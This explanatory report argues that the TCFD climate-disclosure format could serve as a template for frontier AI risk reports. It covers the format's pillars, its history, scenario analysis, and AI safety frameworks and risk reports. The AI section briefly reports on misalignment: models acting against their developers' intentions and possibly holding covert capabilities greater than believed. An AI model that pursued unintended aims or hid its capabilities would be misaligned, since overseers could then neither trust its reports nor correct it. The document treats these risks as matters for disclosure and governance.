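# The TCFD climate reporting format as a template for AI risk reports

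## What does the TCFD format ask a company to report?

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) was an industry group that recommended what companies should tell their investors about climate change. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the world's financial system, set it up in December 2015, after the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors asked how the financial sector could take account of climate. Michael Bloomberg chaired it. Its 32 members came from banks, insurers, pension funds, asset managers, accounting firms, rating agencies and large industrial companies, and so included both people who write company reports and people who read them. *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures*, published in June 2017, sets out the format. By November 2022 the TCFD counted more than 4,000 supporting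 organisations in over 100 countries. It disbanded in October 2023, but IFRS S2, the climate standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in June 2023, incorporates its recommendations.

The Task Force wrote for investors, lenders and insurance underwriters, who all risk money based on what a company tells them. Climate reports existed before 2015, but most gave emissions and similar figures. A bank that knows how much carbon dioxide a borrower emits still does not know whether a carbon tax would stop that borrower from repaying its loan. The TCFD found that readers of the older reports complained about this gap, about boilerplate, and about figures they could not compare between companies. The worry was that markets would misprice companies and then correct abruptly. Nobody knew how large the mispricing might be. The Task Force cited a 2015 estimate by the Economist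 Intelligence Unit that put the value at risk from climate change, up to the end of the century, between $4.2 trillion and $43 trillion.

The Task Force made voluntary recommendations. It asked every organisation with public shares or debt to report on climate in its annual financial filing, which contains the audited accounts, rather than in a separate sustainability report. It expected that the finance director and audit committee would then check the climate pages much as they check the rest of the filing.

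### Physical risk and transition risk

The TCFD divided climate risk into physical risk and transition risk. Physical risk comes from the changing climate itself. It can be acute, as when a cyclone or flood shuts a factory, or chronic, as when seas rise or a region grows hotter and drier. Transition risk comes from the move to an economy that emits less carbon. A government may tax emissions, a court may award damages, a cleaner technology may make an old plant worthless, customers may switch to other products, or a whole industry's reputation may suffer.

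Transition risk and physical risk tend to move in opposite directions. If governments act fast, companies face heavy transition risk soon but less physical risk later. If governments do little, companies face less transition risk soon but more physical risk later. A company can therefore be safe in one future and ruined in another, so the Task Force wanted companies to look at more than one. It also asked about opportunities, such as savings on energy or sales of low-carbon products.

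Saltmarsh Cement, a company invented for this example, has two plants, one inland and one on an estuary. It sells 2 million tonnes of cement a year and makes an operating profit of $40 million. Its kilns emit 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, for which it pays a carbon price of $20 a tonne. The estuary plant floods now and then. The kiln emissions expose Saltmarsh to transition risk, and the flooding is a physical risk.

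### The eleven recommended disclosures

In the TCFD format, information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could change a reader's decision. A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent account of how the future could unfold. It is not a forecast and need not be likely. In scenario analysis, a company works out how several different scenarios would affect it and what it would do in each, using words, numbers or both.

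The format has four headings, usually called pillars: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The pillars contain eleven specific items to report, called the recommended disclosures. The right-hand column below gives examples of what a good report from Saltmarsh would contain.

| Pillar | Recommended disclosure | A good answer from Saltmarsh Cement |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | (a) How the board oversees climate risks and opportunities | The audit committee gets a climate paper every quarter. In March the board sent back a plan for a new kiln because nobody had costed it at a higher carbon price. |
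| Governance | (b) What management does to assess and manage them | The operations director answers for climate risk, sees monthly emissions and flood data from both plants, and reports to the audit committee. |
| Strategy | (a) Which risks and opportunities the company sees over the short, medium and long term | To 2028: a rising carbon price. To 2035: builders switching to low-carbon cement, which Saltmarsh could also sell. To 2050, when the kilns wear out: worse floods on the estuary. |
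| Strategy | (b) How they affect the business, its strategy and its financial planning | Carbon cost $24 million this year. The budget holds $15 million for equipment to make a lower-carbon blend. Insurance for the estuary plant has gone up. |
| Strategy | (c) How resilient the strategy is under different climate scenarios, including one of 2°C or lower | Results for a 2°C scenario and for a high-warming scenario, with what the company would change in each (worked out below). |
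| Risk management | (a) How the company identifies and assesses climate risks | Engineers and accountants score each risk once a year for likelihood and cost, on the scale they use for fuel prices and accidents. They also follow draft carbon laws. |
| Risk management | (b) How it manages them | A flood wall cuts the risk, insurance carries part of what remains, and the company accepts losses of up to $5 million a year. |
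| Risk management | (c) How this fits into its overall risk management | Climate risks stand in the same register as all others, and the same committee reviews them on the same dates. |
| Metrics and targets | (a) The metrics it uses | Days lost to flooding in each of the past five years; the share of revenue from low-carbon cement; the carbon price of $80 that it assumes when judging new investments; the part of executive pay that depends on emissions. |
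| Metrics and targets | (b) Greenhouse gas emissions, and the related risks | 1.2 million tonnes from its own kilns (Scope 1), 80,000 tonnes from the electricity it buys (Scope 2) and, if appropriate, an estimate for suppliers and customers (Scope 3). |
| Metrics and targets | (c) Its targets, and its performance against them | Cut kiln emissions per tonne of cement by 30% between 2025 and 2035. The first year brought 1%, against a plan of 3%. |

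A well-run company could answer most of these questions from its files, but Strategy (c), the resilience disclosure, requires new analysis. The TCFD suggested that companies discuss where climate could affect their strategy, how the strategy might change in response, and which scenarios and time horizons they had used. Companies could choose their own 2°C scenario, provided its emissions followed a path consistent with holding warming to 2°C.

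Suppose that in Saltmarsh's 2°C scenario the carbon price reaches $80 a tonne by 2035 and sales stay where they are. The company's carbon bill rises from $24 million to $96 million, and the extra $72 million is more than its entire profit. If Saltmarsh meets its target of cutting emissions by 30%, the bill comes to about $67 million, which is still $43 million more than today. To keep its present profit, the company would have to charge about $22 more for each tonne of cement. In the high-warming scenario, the carbon price stays at $20, but the estuary floods badly once a decade, closing the plant for two months each time.

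A good disclosure gives both results, names the assumption that matters most (here, whether builders will pay the extra $22), and explains what Saltmarsh would do if they refused, perhaps close the older kiln. Saltmarsh could also formally meet Strategy (c) with a poor disclosure, stating only that management has considered a range of scenarios and believes the strategy to be resilient.

Not every company has to report all eleven items. The TCFD wanted the governance and risk management items in every company's annual filing because it thought many investors need that context to judge a company's results. It wanted the strategy and metrics items there only where the information is material. It also asked companies with annual revenue above $1 billion in four industry groups (energy; transport; materials and buildings; and agriculture, food and forest products) to consider publishing the strategy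 and metrics items elsewhere even when they judge them immaterial. Saltmarsh is in one of those groups but is too small for the extra request. It would still find it hard to leave those items out of its filing as immaterial, because they involve a cost larger than its profit.

The Task Force also set seven principles for disclosure quality, including that disclosures should be specific and complete, comparable between companies in a sector, consistent over time, and verifiable. These principles are hard to meet. For example, two cement makers can both follow the format exactly and still choose different carbon prices, years and scenarios, which makes their reports less comparable even when the headings match.

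### What AI developers publish

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer expert questions in biology and work for hours on a computer without help. A frontier developer may publish three documents about the severe risks of its models.

The first is a safety framework, a standing policy on which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the earliest one in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Many frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared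 the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine of them. The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, the company plans to run filters that block dangerous requests, limit who may bypass the filters, and guard the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) against theft. A company can rewrite its own framework, and the version in force since 8 July 2026 was Anthropic's fifth that year.

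A system card covers one model. The developer publishes it when releasing the model, to report how it tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it applied.

The newest of the three is the frontier risk report, in which a developer assesses the severe risks of its models and safeguards taken together, whether or not it is releasing anything. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly available models. It must also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered, either by acting against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings or by automating research. The report must describe how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on what they can do, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. The company must also explain whether it believes the benefits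 justify that risk, and why.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, gives an idea of the result. The part on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, presents an argument in eight numbered claims, then lists ways the argument could be wrong. One is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that it has no plans to release, which a document tied to product launches could easily have missed.

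### Who bears the risk

A TCFD report covers how climate change may affect the company, whereas a frontier risk report covers how the company's models may affect everyone else. In both, the company explains how it finds and handles large, uncertain dangers that past data is not enough to assess.

Under the TCFD format, a flood at Saltmarsh's estuary plant belongs in the report because Saltmarsh pays for the repairs. Saltmarsh may leave out the harm its carbon dioxide does to farmers on another continent unless that harm leads to a tax, a lawsuit or a lost customer for the company. Even the emissions figures are included largely because heavy emitters are more exposed to transition risk, as the TCFD explained in a footnote. Anthropic, by contrast, uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy*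 calls for weighing costs and benefits from the standpoint of the world at large. A pandemic that began with a model's help would count in full under that policy, even if the developer lost no money.

The materiality test therefore cannot carry over unchanged, because it depends on whose decisions the information might change, and most of the people a frontier model could harm are not shareholders. The following chapters discuss whether the rest of the format, which was made for the risks that climate poses to companies, can organise reports on the risks that AI developers create for others.

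## Why did the Task Force choose these four headings?

The Task Force chose governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets because, it wrote, they are "core elements of how organizations operate". The choice also reflects the conditions that the Task Force had to meet and what companies and investors told it during two rounds of public comment.

### How the format came about

In April 2015, the G20 met in Washington and asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to bring officials and private firms together to discuss climate and finance. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, chaired the FSB. The meeting took place that September, and the TCFD recalled that the discussion kept coming back to a lack of good information. In November, the FSB proposed a task force whose recommendations had to be voluntary, respect materiality and weigh costs against benefits. They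 were also not to add to the many reporting schemes that companies already faced.

The FSB had little choice about the first condition, because its decisions bind nobody (FSB, *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures*, 2023, opening page). The Task Force therefore had to write something companies would be willing to use.

Of the 32 Task Force members the FSB picked, 16 came from finance, eight from other industries, eight from accounting firms, rating agencies and similar organizations, and none from environmental groups. The finance members included people from BlackRock, JPMorgan Chase and Swiss Re. Those from other industries included people from the oil company Eni, the mining company BHP Billiton and the carmaker Daimler, which would have to write the reports.

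In April 2016, the Task Force asked for comments on the scope of its work, and 203 people and organisations replied. Most wanted forward-looking disclosures. The Task Force then held 128 interviews with people at companies and investors before publishing a draft in December 2016. The draft drew 320 responses from 30 countries, including 15 of the G20's members, according to IAS Plus' *TCFD publishes final recommendations on climate-related financial disclosures* (2017). Readers and writers of company reports replied in almost equal numbers (45% and 44%), but 57% of the responses came from Europe and under 1% from the Middle East and Africa. The Task Force published its final report in June 2017.

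### Headings that any company could fill in

The Task Force wanted every company with public shares or debt to use the format. A bank, an airline and a cement maker face different climate risks, but each has a board, a strategy, some way of handling risk, and figures it tracks. Headings based on specific risks, such as floods or carbon taxes, would have left many companies with nothing to report under some of them.

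The headings also reflected the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which the TCFD cited as a reminder that weak governance and poor risk management can destroy the value of investments. Investors had since asked for more information on both. The Task Force adapted its seven principles for good disclosure from an earlier set written for banks' risk reports. The accounting firm PwC, which had a partner on the Task Force, wrote in its *TCFD Final Report* that the core recommendations were already a well-recognised basis for reporting on many risks. Very little in the four headings is specific to climate, which helps explain why people in other fields have wanted to borrow them.

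The Task Force also hoped the format would change how companies worked internally. Some companies had nobody formally responsible for climate risk, and in some the climate specialists hardly spoke to the finance department. A company that must describe its board's role, its managers' role and its risk process in an annual filing has to get those people to talk to each other.

The drawback of such general headings is that five of the eleven items (two on governance, three on risk management) are about the company's processes. Saltmarsh Cement, the invented company from the previous chapter, could answer all five with committee names, meeting dates and a description of its risk register, without telling the reader whether its flood wall was high enough.

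To make up for some of this generality, the Task Force wrote extra guidance for four kinds of financial firm (banks, insurers, asset managers and asset owners such as pension funds) and for the four industry groups with the highest emissions and energy and water use. Respondents found the suggested metrics hard to compare between companies and asked how they related to financial results. The Task Force simplified the metrics, but one had a more serious flaw.

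In its draft, the Task Force asked investment funds to report their share of the emissions of the companies they owned, per million dollars invested. Suppose Saltmarsh's shares are worth $400 million in total and a fund owns $4 million of them, or 1%. The fund's share of the kiln emissions is 12,000 tonnes, or 3,000 tonnes per million dollars. If the share price doubles, the figure falls to 1,500 tonnes, though the kilns emit as much as before. After respondents pointed this out, the Task Force switched to a measure of how carbon-intensive the companies in a fund are, which does not depend on how much of each company the fund owns. It also conceded that carbon footprints of this kind should not necessarily be read as measures of risk.

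### Voluntary, but inside the annual filing

A voluntary format needs somebody to press companies to use it. PwC noted that the G20 would not formally approve a report by a private-sector group, and it expected some countries to regulate and others only to issue guidance. The Task Force therefore asked pension funds and other large investors to urge companies and asset managers to report. Several worried about becoming a "policing body". The Task Force acknowledged that they had other priorities, but still asked them to help.

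The Task Force also tied the format to existing law. Companies were publishing climate information in many places, from questionnaires for regulators to sustainability reports. The Task Force found that in most G20 countries, companies with public shares or debt already had a legal duty to disclose material risks in their financial filings. Because climate risks could be material, it could present its voluntary format as a way to meet that duty.

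Many respondents wanted the freedom to put some or all of the information in other reports, and some did not want to put anything in a financial filing unless they had found it to be material. The Task Force kept the annual filing as the default but allowed exceptions. Where national rules on filings conflict with an item, a company may publish that item in another official report, if that report comes out at least once a year and goes through similar internal checks.

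Putting the information in the filing probably made it more reliable, since finance staff and the audit committee would look at it. It also increased companies' legal risk. Some respondents feared that companies would be sued over statements about a very uncertain future, and a lawyer with that fear has good reason to make specific statements vague.

### Why two headings escape the materiality test

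The recommendations on strategy and on metrics and targets end with the words "where such information is material", but those on governance and risk management do not. Davies, Green and Htut (2017), writing for the law firm Latham & Watkins, listed materiality first among the key changes from the draft. Respondents had asked which items depended on materiality.

The TCFD also argued for treating the headings differently because investors cannot diversify away climate risk. An investor who worries about a flood at Saltmarsh can spread money over a hundred companies, so that one flooded plant hardly matters. Spreading money does not help if climate change hurts nearly every industry at once.

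The rule also helps readers understand why a company left a risk out, although the Task Force did not spell out this advantage. Its guidance on risk management asks companies to explain how they decide what is material. If Saltmarsh left out its carbon costs as immaterial, readers could still see who had made that judgement and how. Without this explanation, they could not tell whether a company had considered the question at all. The Task Force also warned companies not to dismiss a risk as immaterial just because it might take a long time to arrive.

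Still, the bargain favours companies. The items every company must report to follow the format are mostly descriptions of process, which are easy to write. A company may use its own judgement to leave out emissions, targets and the resilience disclosure, which can embarrass it.

The Task Force made an extra request of companies in the four high-emission industry groups with more than $1 billion in revenue. It chose that threshold because about 2,250 of the roughly 15,000 companies in those groups exceeded it, and those 2,250 produced over 90% of the groups' direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy.

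At least one change after the draft increased the demands on companies. In the draft, the Task Force asked only energy companies to consider disclosing whether executive pay depended on climate performance. Most respondents who commented wanted other companies to be asked too, and in the final report the Task Force extended the request to any company for which climate is material.

### Scenarios, but no standard scenario

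The resilience disclosure drew some of the most detailed objections. Many organisations agreed that scenario analysis was useful but wanted the Task Force to name standard scenarios and clarify what to disclose. They also asked it to spare smaller companies.

The Task Force met some of these requests. It clarified that companies should consider a scenario of 2°C or lower and, where relevant, one with greater physical risks. It also used the $1 billion threshold to identify the companies that should do more thorough analysis. It turned down the request for standard scenarios, calling the idea "intuitively appealing" but impractical for the time being, because the published climate scenarios were not suited to consistent use across industries, or even across companies within one industry. It expected companies to learn by doing and encouraged others to develop better scenarios, data and tools.

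The Task Force also declined to say how many years "short", "medium" and "long" term should mean. Companies often plan their operations one or two years ahead and their investments two to five years ahead, while a cement kiln may run for decades. The Task Force thought fixed periods would stop companies from considering the risks particular to their own business.

This flexibility made the format easier for companies to adopt but harder for investors to use. Saltmarsh assumed a carbon price of $80 a tonne in its 2°C scenario, which added $72 million to its annual costs. A rival with identical emissions could assume $40 and report an extra $24 million, though both companies pay $20 today. An investor who compared only the results would think Saltmarsh was three times as exposed, when it had only made a more cautious assumption. The Task Force may well have been right that no suitable standard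 existed in 2017, but the respondents who asked for one had found a real weakness in the format.

### From recommendations to rules

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a private body under the same foundation that oversees international accounting standards, built the format into formal standards. After receiving more than 1,400 comment letters on its drafts, the ISSB issued IFRS S2 and a companion standard, IFRS S1, on sustainability reporting in general. Companies that use them must report alongside their financial statements, as the Task Force had recommended. To ease the start, the ISSB lets companies leave out emissions from suppliers and customers in the first year.

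The ISSB cannot compel anyone either. In July 2023, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, endorsed both standards and called on its 130 member jurisdictions to consider how to use them. The FSB reported that by that October all its member jurisdictions had some climate disclosure requirement, guidance or expectation, or had taken steps towards one, though it counted even a proposal as a step. With the Task Force's work finished, the FSB asked the ISSB to monitor companies' progress from 2024.

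The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, made the 2017 report a defined term in its Handbook, *TCFD Final Report*, so its rules can refer directly to the Task Force's text. In the United States, the attempt to make similar reporting compulsory has largely stalled.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, approved climate rules in March 2024. It had received more than 24,000 comments, and the vote split along party lines, according to AP's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026). According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, the rules covered much of the same ground as the TCFD, including governance, risk management, scenario analysis and larger companies' emissions where material. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rules in April 2024, before they took effect.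 It stopped defending them in court in March 2025.

On 29 May 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rules entirely. It argued that they exceeded its legal authority, cost too much for what investors would learn, and did not fit an approach based on what is material for each company. Comments closed on 3 August, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026), which also suggests that American companies could use the ISSB standards if their investors still want climate information. The proposal still appears to be pending in late November 2026. Even if the SEC rescinds the rules, companies must still report climate matters where general disclosure law requires it.

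The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants materiality to be "the only standard" for disclosure, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). On that view, the Task Force was wrong to exempt governance and risk management from its materiality test.

California passed two climate reporting laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report every two years on climate-related financial risk, which is also the subject of a TCFD report. The state's rules for both laws took effect on 12 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Foundational SB 253 And SB 261 Regulation* (2026). On 9 November, the federal appeals court for the region ruled that SB 261 probably violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The court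 had already blocked the law in 2025 while it considered the appeal, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

The court left in place a company's duty to report its direct emissions and those from the energy it buys, because it saw these figures as commercial speech, which gets weaker constitutional protection. It treated risk reports, and estimates of emissions by suppliers and customers, as noncommercial speech. A state that compels noncommercial speech must pass a much stricter test, which California probably could not pass, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*. The ruling is preliminary, so the case continues, but Simpson Thacher (2026) confirmed on 20 November that the injunction covers the whole of SB 261.

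### What a designer of AI reports would have to decide again

The Task Force needed general headings because thousands of companies in unrelated industries had to use them. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier AI safety frameworks, and they all make similar products. Someone designing a format for AI risk reports could therefore ask much more specific questions, such as how a model performed on a given test of its ability to help with biological weapons, and rely less on descriptions of process.

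The designer would also have to decide where to publish the reports. Climate disclosures went into annual filings that finance directors, audit committees and regulators already took seriously. AI safety reports have no obvious equivalent. A developer without publicly traded shares may not publish a full annual filing, and a filing written for investors would again raise the question of whether harm to outsiders counts. Annual reporting may also be too infrequent, given that Anthropic has committed to a risk report every three to six months.

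The case for making some disclosures unconditional is at least as strong for AI as for climate. Just as investors cannot diversify away climate risk, members of the public cannot avoid a pandemic by refusing to use the AI model that helped to start it. But an AI format that copied the TCFD's split exactly would let developers decide whether to publish their test results. Outsiders need those results most, so it would be better to make them compulsory too.

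Scenarios would be harder to adapt for AI risk reports. The Task Force could ask companies for a 2°C scenario and leave the details to them because nearly 200 governments had agreed in Paris to hold warming well below that level. Governments have set no comparable reference point for AI capabilities, so the designer of an AI template would have to write some common scenarios or accept that developers' answers would be difficult to compare.

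Finally, someone would have to decide whether to make the reports compulsory. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, a law that forced developers to publish their views on catastrophic risk could face the same objection as SB 261. A law that required them to report measurements of their own models might be more likely to survive a legal challenge, though no court has applied the November ruling to AI.

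## How does scenario analysis work, and when should it use words or numbers?

Companies used scenarios long before they reported on climate. Royal Dutch Shell started in the early 1970s, and by 2017 companies such as BHP Billiton and ConocoPhillips were using climate scenarios to assess their businesses, according to the TCFD's *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017), a technical supplement to its final report.

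Many companies found the resilience disclosure hard to write, so in 2020 the TCFD published a longer manual, *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies*. It estimated that a scenario exercise often takes a handful of full-time staff three to nine months.

### The method, step by step

Fellside Glass is a second invented company, with illustrative figures. Its furnaces emit 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and it pays $30 for each tonne. It earns an annual profit of $200 million and can pass half of any change in its carbon bill on to its customers.

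Fellside would first put a board committee in charge and check whether climate could be material to it. With a $30 million carbon bill, climate clearly could be.

It then needs a short, focused question that leads to a decision, as the 2020 guidance recommends. "How will climate change affect us?" is too broad to do that. Fellside's gas furnaces are wearing out, so it might ask which kind of furnace to install, given what carbon, gas and electricity could cost over the next 20 years. The question also determines how far ahead to look. The Task Force warned that a short horizon tends to simply extend today's trends, while over a very long one the uncertainties can overwhelm the analysis. It suggested considering the life of a company's main assets and the years used in climate policy, such as 2030 and 2050.

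The company next identifies the driving forces, the outside factors that will shape the answer over a long period. Fellside would probably list the carbon price, the price of electricity, the reliability of large electric furnaces, competition from aluminium cans, and imports from countries that do not tax carbon. It would separate the fairly predictable forces from the uncertain ones, because scenarios should differ on the uncertain ones. Common mistakes include listing too many trends and treating something predictable as uncertain.

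Fellside can then borrow scenarios or write its own. Each scenario needs an outcome and a pathway from today to that outcome. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, and the International Energy Agency both publish scenarios based on far more modelling than a glassmaker could afford. The drug company Novo Nordisk borrowed three from the IPCC, with warming by 2100 of 0.9–2.3°C in the mildest and 3.2–4.5°C in the most severe. The drawback is that these scenarios often cover the whole world or large regions, because researchers write them for policymakers.

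The property group Lendlease wrote four scenarios of its own, made a short video of each, and took more than 200 senior managers through one-day workshops. The company says this got busy people to engage with the subject and led to new sustainability targets. But investors tend to find scenarios that companies write themselves less transparent and harder to compare.

The guidance suggests three or four scenarios. Managers given two tend to call one good and the other bad, while those given three tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. The technical supplement adds that scenarios should be plausible, clearly different, internally consistent, relevant to the company, and challenging to its usual assumptions.

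The supplement also distinguishes scenarios from sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption and recalculates the result to see how much it matters. By that definition, the first chapter's calculation for Saltmarsh Cement, which raised the carbon price to $80 and held sales constant, was a sensitivity analysis. To turn it into a scenario, Saltmarsh would have to explain why the price rose and what else changed with it.

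For each scenario, Fellside would work out the effects on its costs, sales, assets and suppliers, and how it could respond. The most attractive responses help in several scenarios. Installing a furnace that can run on either gas or electricity might be one, if the extra cost is modest.

Fellside would also choose signposts, which are indicators of which scenario the world is moving towards. A signpost is most useful with a trigger, a change that the company has agreed in advance to act on. For example, Fellside could decide now to order electric furnaces if its government legislates for a carbon price above $80. Without a trigger, managers can keep postponing the decision for years as the price rises.

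Finally, Fellside would publish its analysis. Besides the scenarios and time horizons, the TCFD asked heavily exposed companies to disclose their critical assumptions, roughly how sensitive the results are to them, and what the results mean for strategy and finances. Companies new to the method could describe the direction of the effects without figures. Readers need the assumptions to interpret the results, because a "carbon price" can mean a charge on every tonne or only on tonnes above an allowance.

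### Why 2°C, and why no particular model?

The Task Force recommended that companies use a scenario of 2°C or lower, based on the Paris Agreement, and two or three others that suit the company. It argued that a common scenario would help investors judge the size and timing of the effects on one company, across a sector, and between sectors. A common scenario also stops companies from choosing only favorable ones, as an oil company could do by testing itself against three scenarios in which demand for oil keeps rising.

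However, "2°C" specifies a temperature limit but not how governments would meet it. They could use a high carbon tax, or bans and subsidies with hardly any tax. The 2020 guidance pointed out that scenarios with the most ambitious temperature targets often assume large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air, which may not be feasible. The more removal a modeller assumes, the longer companies can keep burning fossil fuels in the scenario.

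As the previous chapter explained, the Task Force rejected a standard scenario as impractical. Naming one model would also have spread that model's mistakes to every company. The central banks' scenarios, discussed below, show that this is a real danger.

### What IFRS S2 requires

IFRS S2 turned the Task Force's request into a requirement. Companies that apply the standard must use scenario analysis to assess their climate resilience. Each company's approach must be "commensurate" with its exposure to climate risks and opportunities and with the skills, capabilities and resources it has for the analysis. It must use all reasonable and supportable information that it can get without undue cost or effort.

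A short narrative would probably be enough for a software firm in rented offices. Fellside, with its large carbon bill and a finance department, would struggle to justify leaving out numbers. A company that lacks the skills can start simply, but the standard anticipates that its methods will improve with practice.

The company must report what the analysis means for its strategy and business model, which significant uncertainties it considered, and how well it could adapt. Its ability to adapt includes having money available and being able to repurpose, upgrade or retire its assets. It must also explain how it did the analysis, including which scenarios, time horizons and key assumptions it used and which operations it covered. It can wait until it renews its strategic plan to redo the scenario analysis, but it must reassess its resilience every year.

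IFRS S2 is looser than the TCFD in one respect. A company must disclose whether any of its scenarios was aligned with the latest international climate agreement, but it does not have to use such a scenario.

### The same future in numbers and in words

Suppose that in Fellside's 2°C scenario the carbon price reaches $140 a tonne by 2035. The table gives the effect on annual profit if emissions stay the same and if Fellside cuts them by 40%. All figures are illustrative.

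| | No cut | 40% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 1 million tonnes | 0.6 million tonnes |
| Carbon bill at $140 a tonne | $140 million | $84 million |
| Increase over today's $30 million | $110 million | $54 million |
| Part that Fellside cannot pass on (half) | $55 million | $27 million |
| Share of today's profit lost | 27.5% | 13.5% |

An investor can check every line and replace $140 with another price. The board learns that the cut is worth $28 million a year in this scenario, which it can compare with the cost of new furnaces. The table omits that cost and holds sales constant. Its results also depend heavily on an assumption that looks minor, that customers pay half the carbon cost. If foreign rivals without a carbon price undercut Fellside and it can pass on nothing, both losses double.

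A narrative version might read like this:

> In the early 2030s, after two summers of crop failure, governments in our main markets raise the carbon price in steep steps and with little warning. Every glassmaker orders electric furnaces at the same time, and the waiting list grows to four years. Some plants get their furnaces but cannot get a grid connection. Drinks companies that have promised low-carbon packaging sign long contracts for aluminium cans, and most of them do not return to glass. We therefore plan to reserve a grid connection and a place in the furnace queue by 2028, before we know whether we will need them.

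Readers learn from this how the trouble could arise, why a good plan might fail, and what Fellside would do early. They cannot tell whether Fellside would lose 5% of its profit or all of it, or whether the reservation is worth its price. They also cannot easily compare Fellside with a rival that tells a different story. A vivid narrative can also mislead, because each added detail makes it more convincing but less likely to come true.

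The 2020 guidance recommends writing the narrative first and then quantifying it. It warns that too much attention to numbers can impair strategic thinking, but notes that investors expect companies to quantify the effects. For Fellside, the narrative gives a reason to calculate the effect of a delay, which the table alone did not. If the furnace queue delays the 40% cut by four years at a price of $140, the company loses $55 million a year in that period instead of $27 million, or $112 million more in total.

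### The central banks' scenarios and their critics

Fellside chose its own carbon price, but many banks and companies take theirs from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors. Its fifth set of long-term scenarios, published in November 2024, contains seven. They include one in which governments keep only the policies they already have, one in which they wait until 2030 and then adopt strict policies, and one in which emissions reach net zero by 2050.

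*Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes the models behind the scenarios. Three models of energy and land use calculate how the world could meet each scenario's climate goals at the lowest cost or with the greatest welfare. An equation called a damage function estimates how much economic output would be lost to changes in the climate. An economic model then calculates the effects on national economies.

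The carbon prices in these scenarios are "shadow prices", meaning the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions within the model. They are not predictions of what companies will pay, because a government could force the same cut through regulation without charging for carbon. A company that copies the price straight into its budget may therefore plan for a charge it never has to pay.

All seven scenarios also assume the same population growth and underlying economic growth, with world output rising from $112 trillion in 2015 to $641 trillion in 2100 before climate damage. A company that uses all seven therefore tests itself against different climate policies but not against economic shocks such as a decade of stagnation.

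The damage estimates have drawn the most criticism. Economists fit damage functions to historical data, so the functions leave out extremes that have not happened yet. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the functions also omit sea-level rise and harm to things without a market price. The functions exclude future adaptation too, which would reduce the losses.

Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, were among the critics. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, written for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, Trust, Joshi, Lenton and colleagues (2023) objected that some financial institutions were reporting mild losses even for a world more than 3°C hotter. They attributed the mild results to models that omitted many of the worst effects, including mass migration and climate tipping points, beyond which parts of the climate system change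 abruptly and may not recover. These omissions matter to actuaries because they care most about outcomes that could ruin an insurer.

The NGFS raised its estimates in its 2024 scenarios, using a new damage function from a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz in *Nature*. *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, by the think tank Carbon Tracker, put the new losses at 15% of world output by 2050 with 2°C of warming and 30% by 2100 with 3°C, three times the earlier figures. Carbon Tracker still thought the scenarios were too optimistic because they assumed strong economic growth despite the warming.

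*Nature* retracted the study on 3 December 2025. The study had projected damage of $38 trillion a year by 2049, according to Retraction Watch (2025). One group of critics had found anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan. The study projected that climate change would lower world output by 62% by 2100, roughly three times earlier estimates, but the result was close to those estimates when Uzbekistan was excluded. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the study understated its uncertainty because it did not properly account for how regional economies move together. He said the results were not statistically significant once he corrected for this.

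The study's authors and Schötz work at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). In a PIK statement (2025), the authors broadly agreed with the criticisms and said the corrections were too large to make without retracting the paper. They maintained that their qualitative conclusions fitted the wider research. Their revised estimate, which had not yet passed peer review, put the loss of income after 26 years at 17% instead of 19%, with a wider range of uncertainty. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored links between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that such links weaken with distance.

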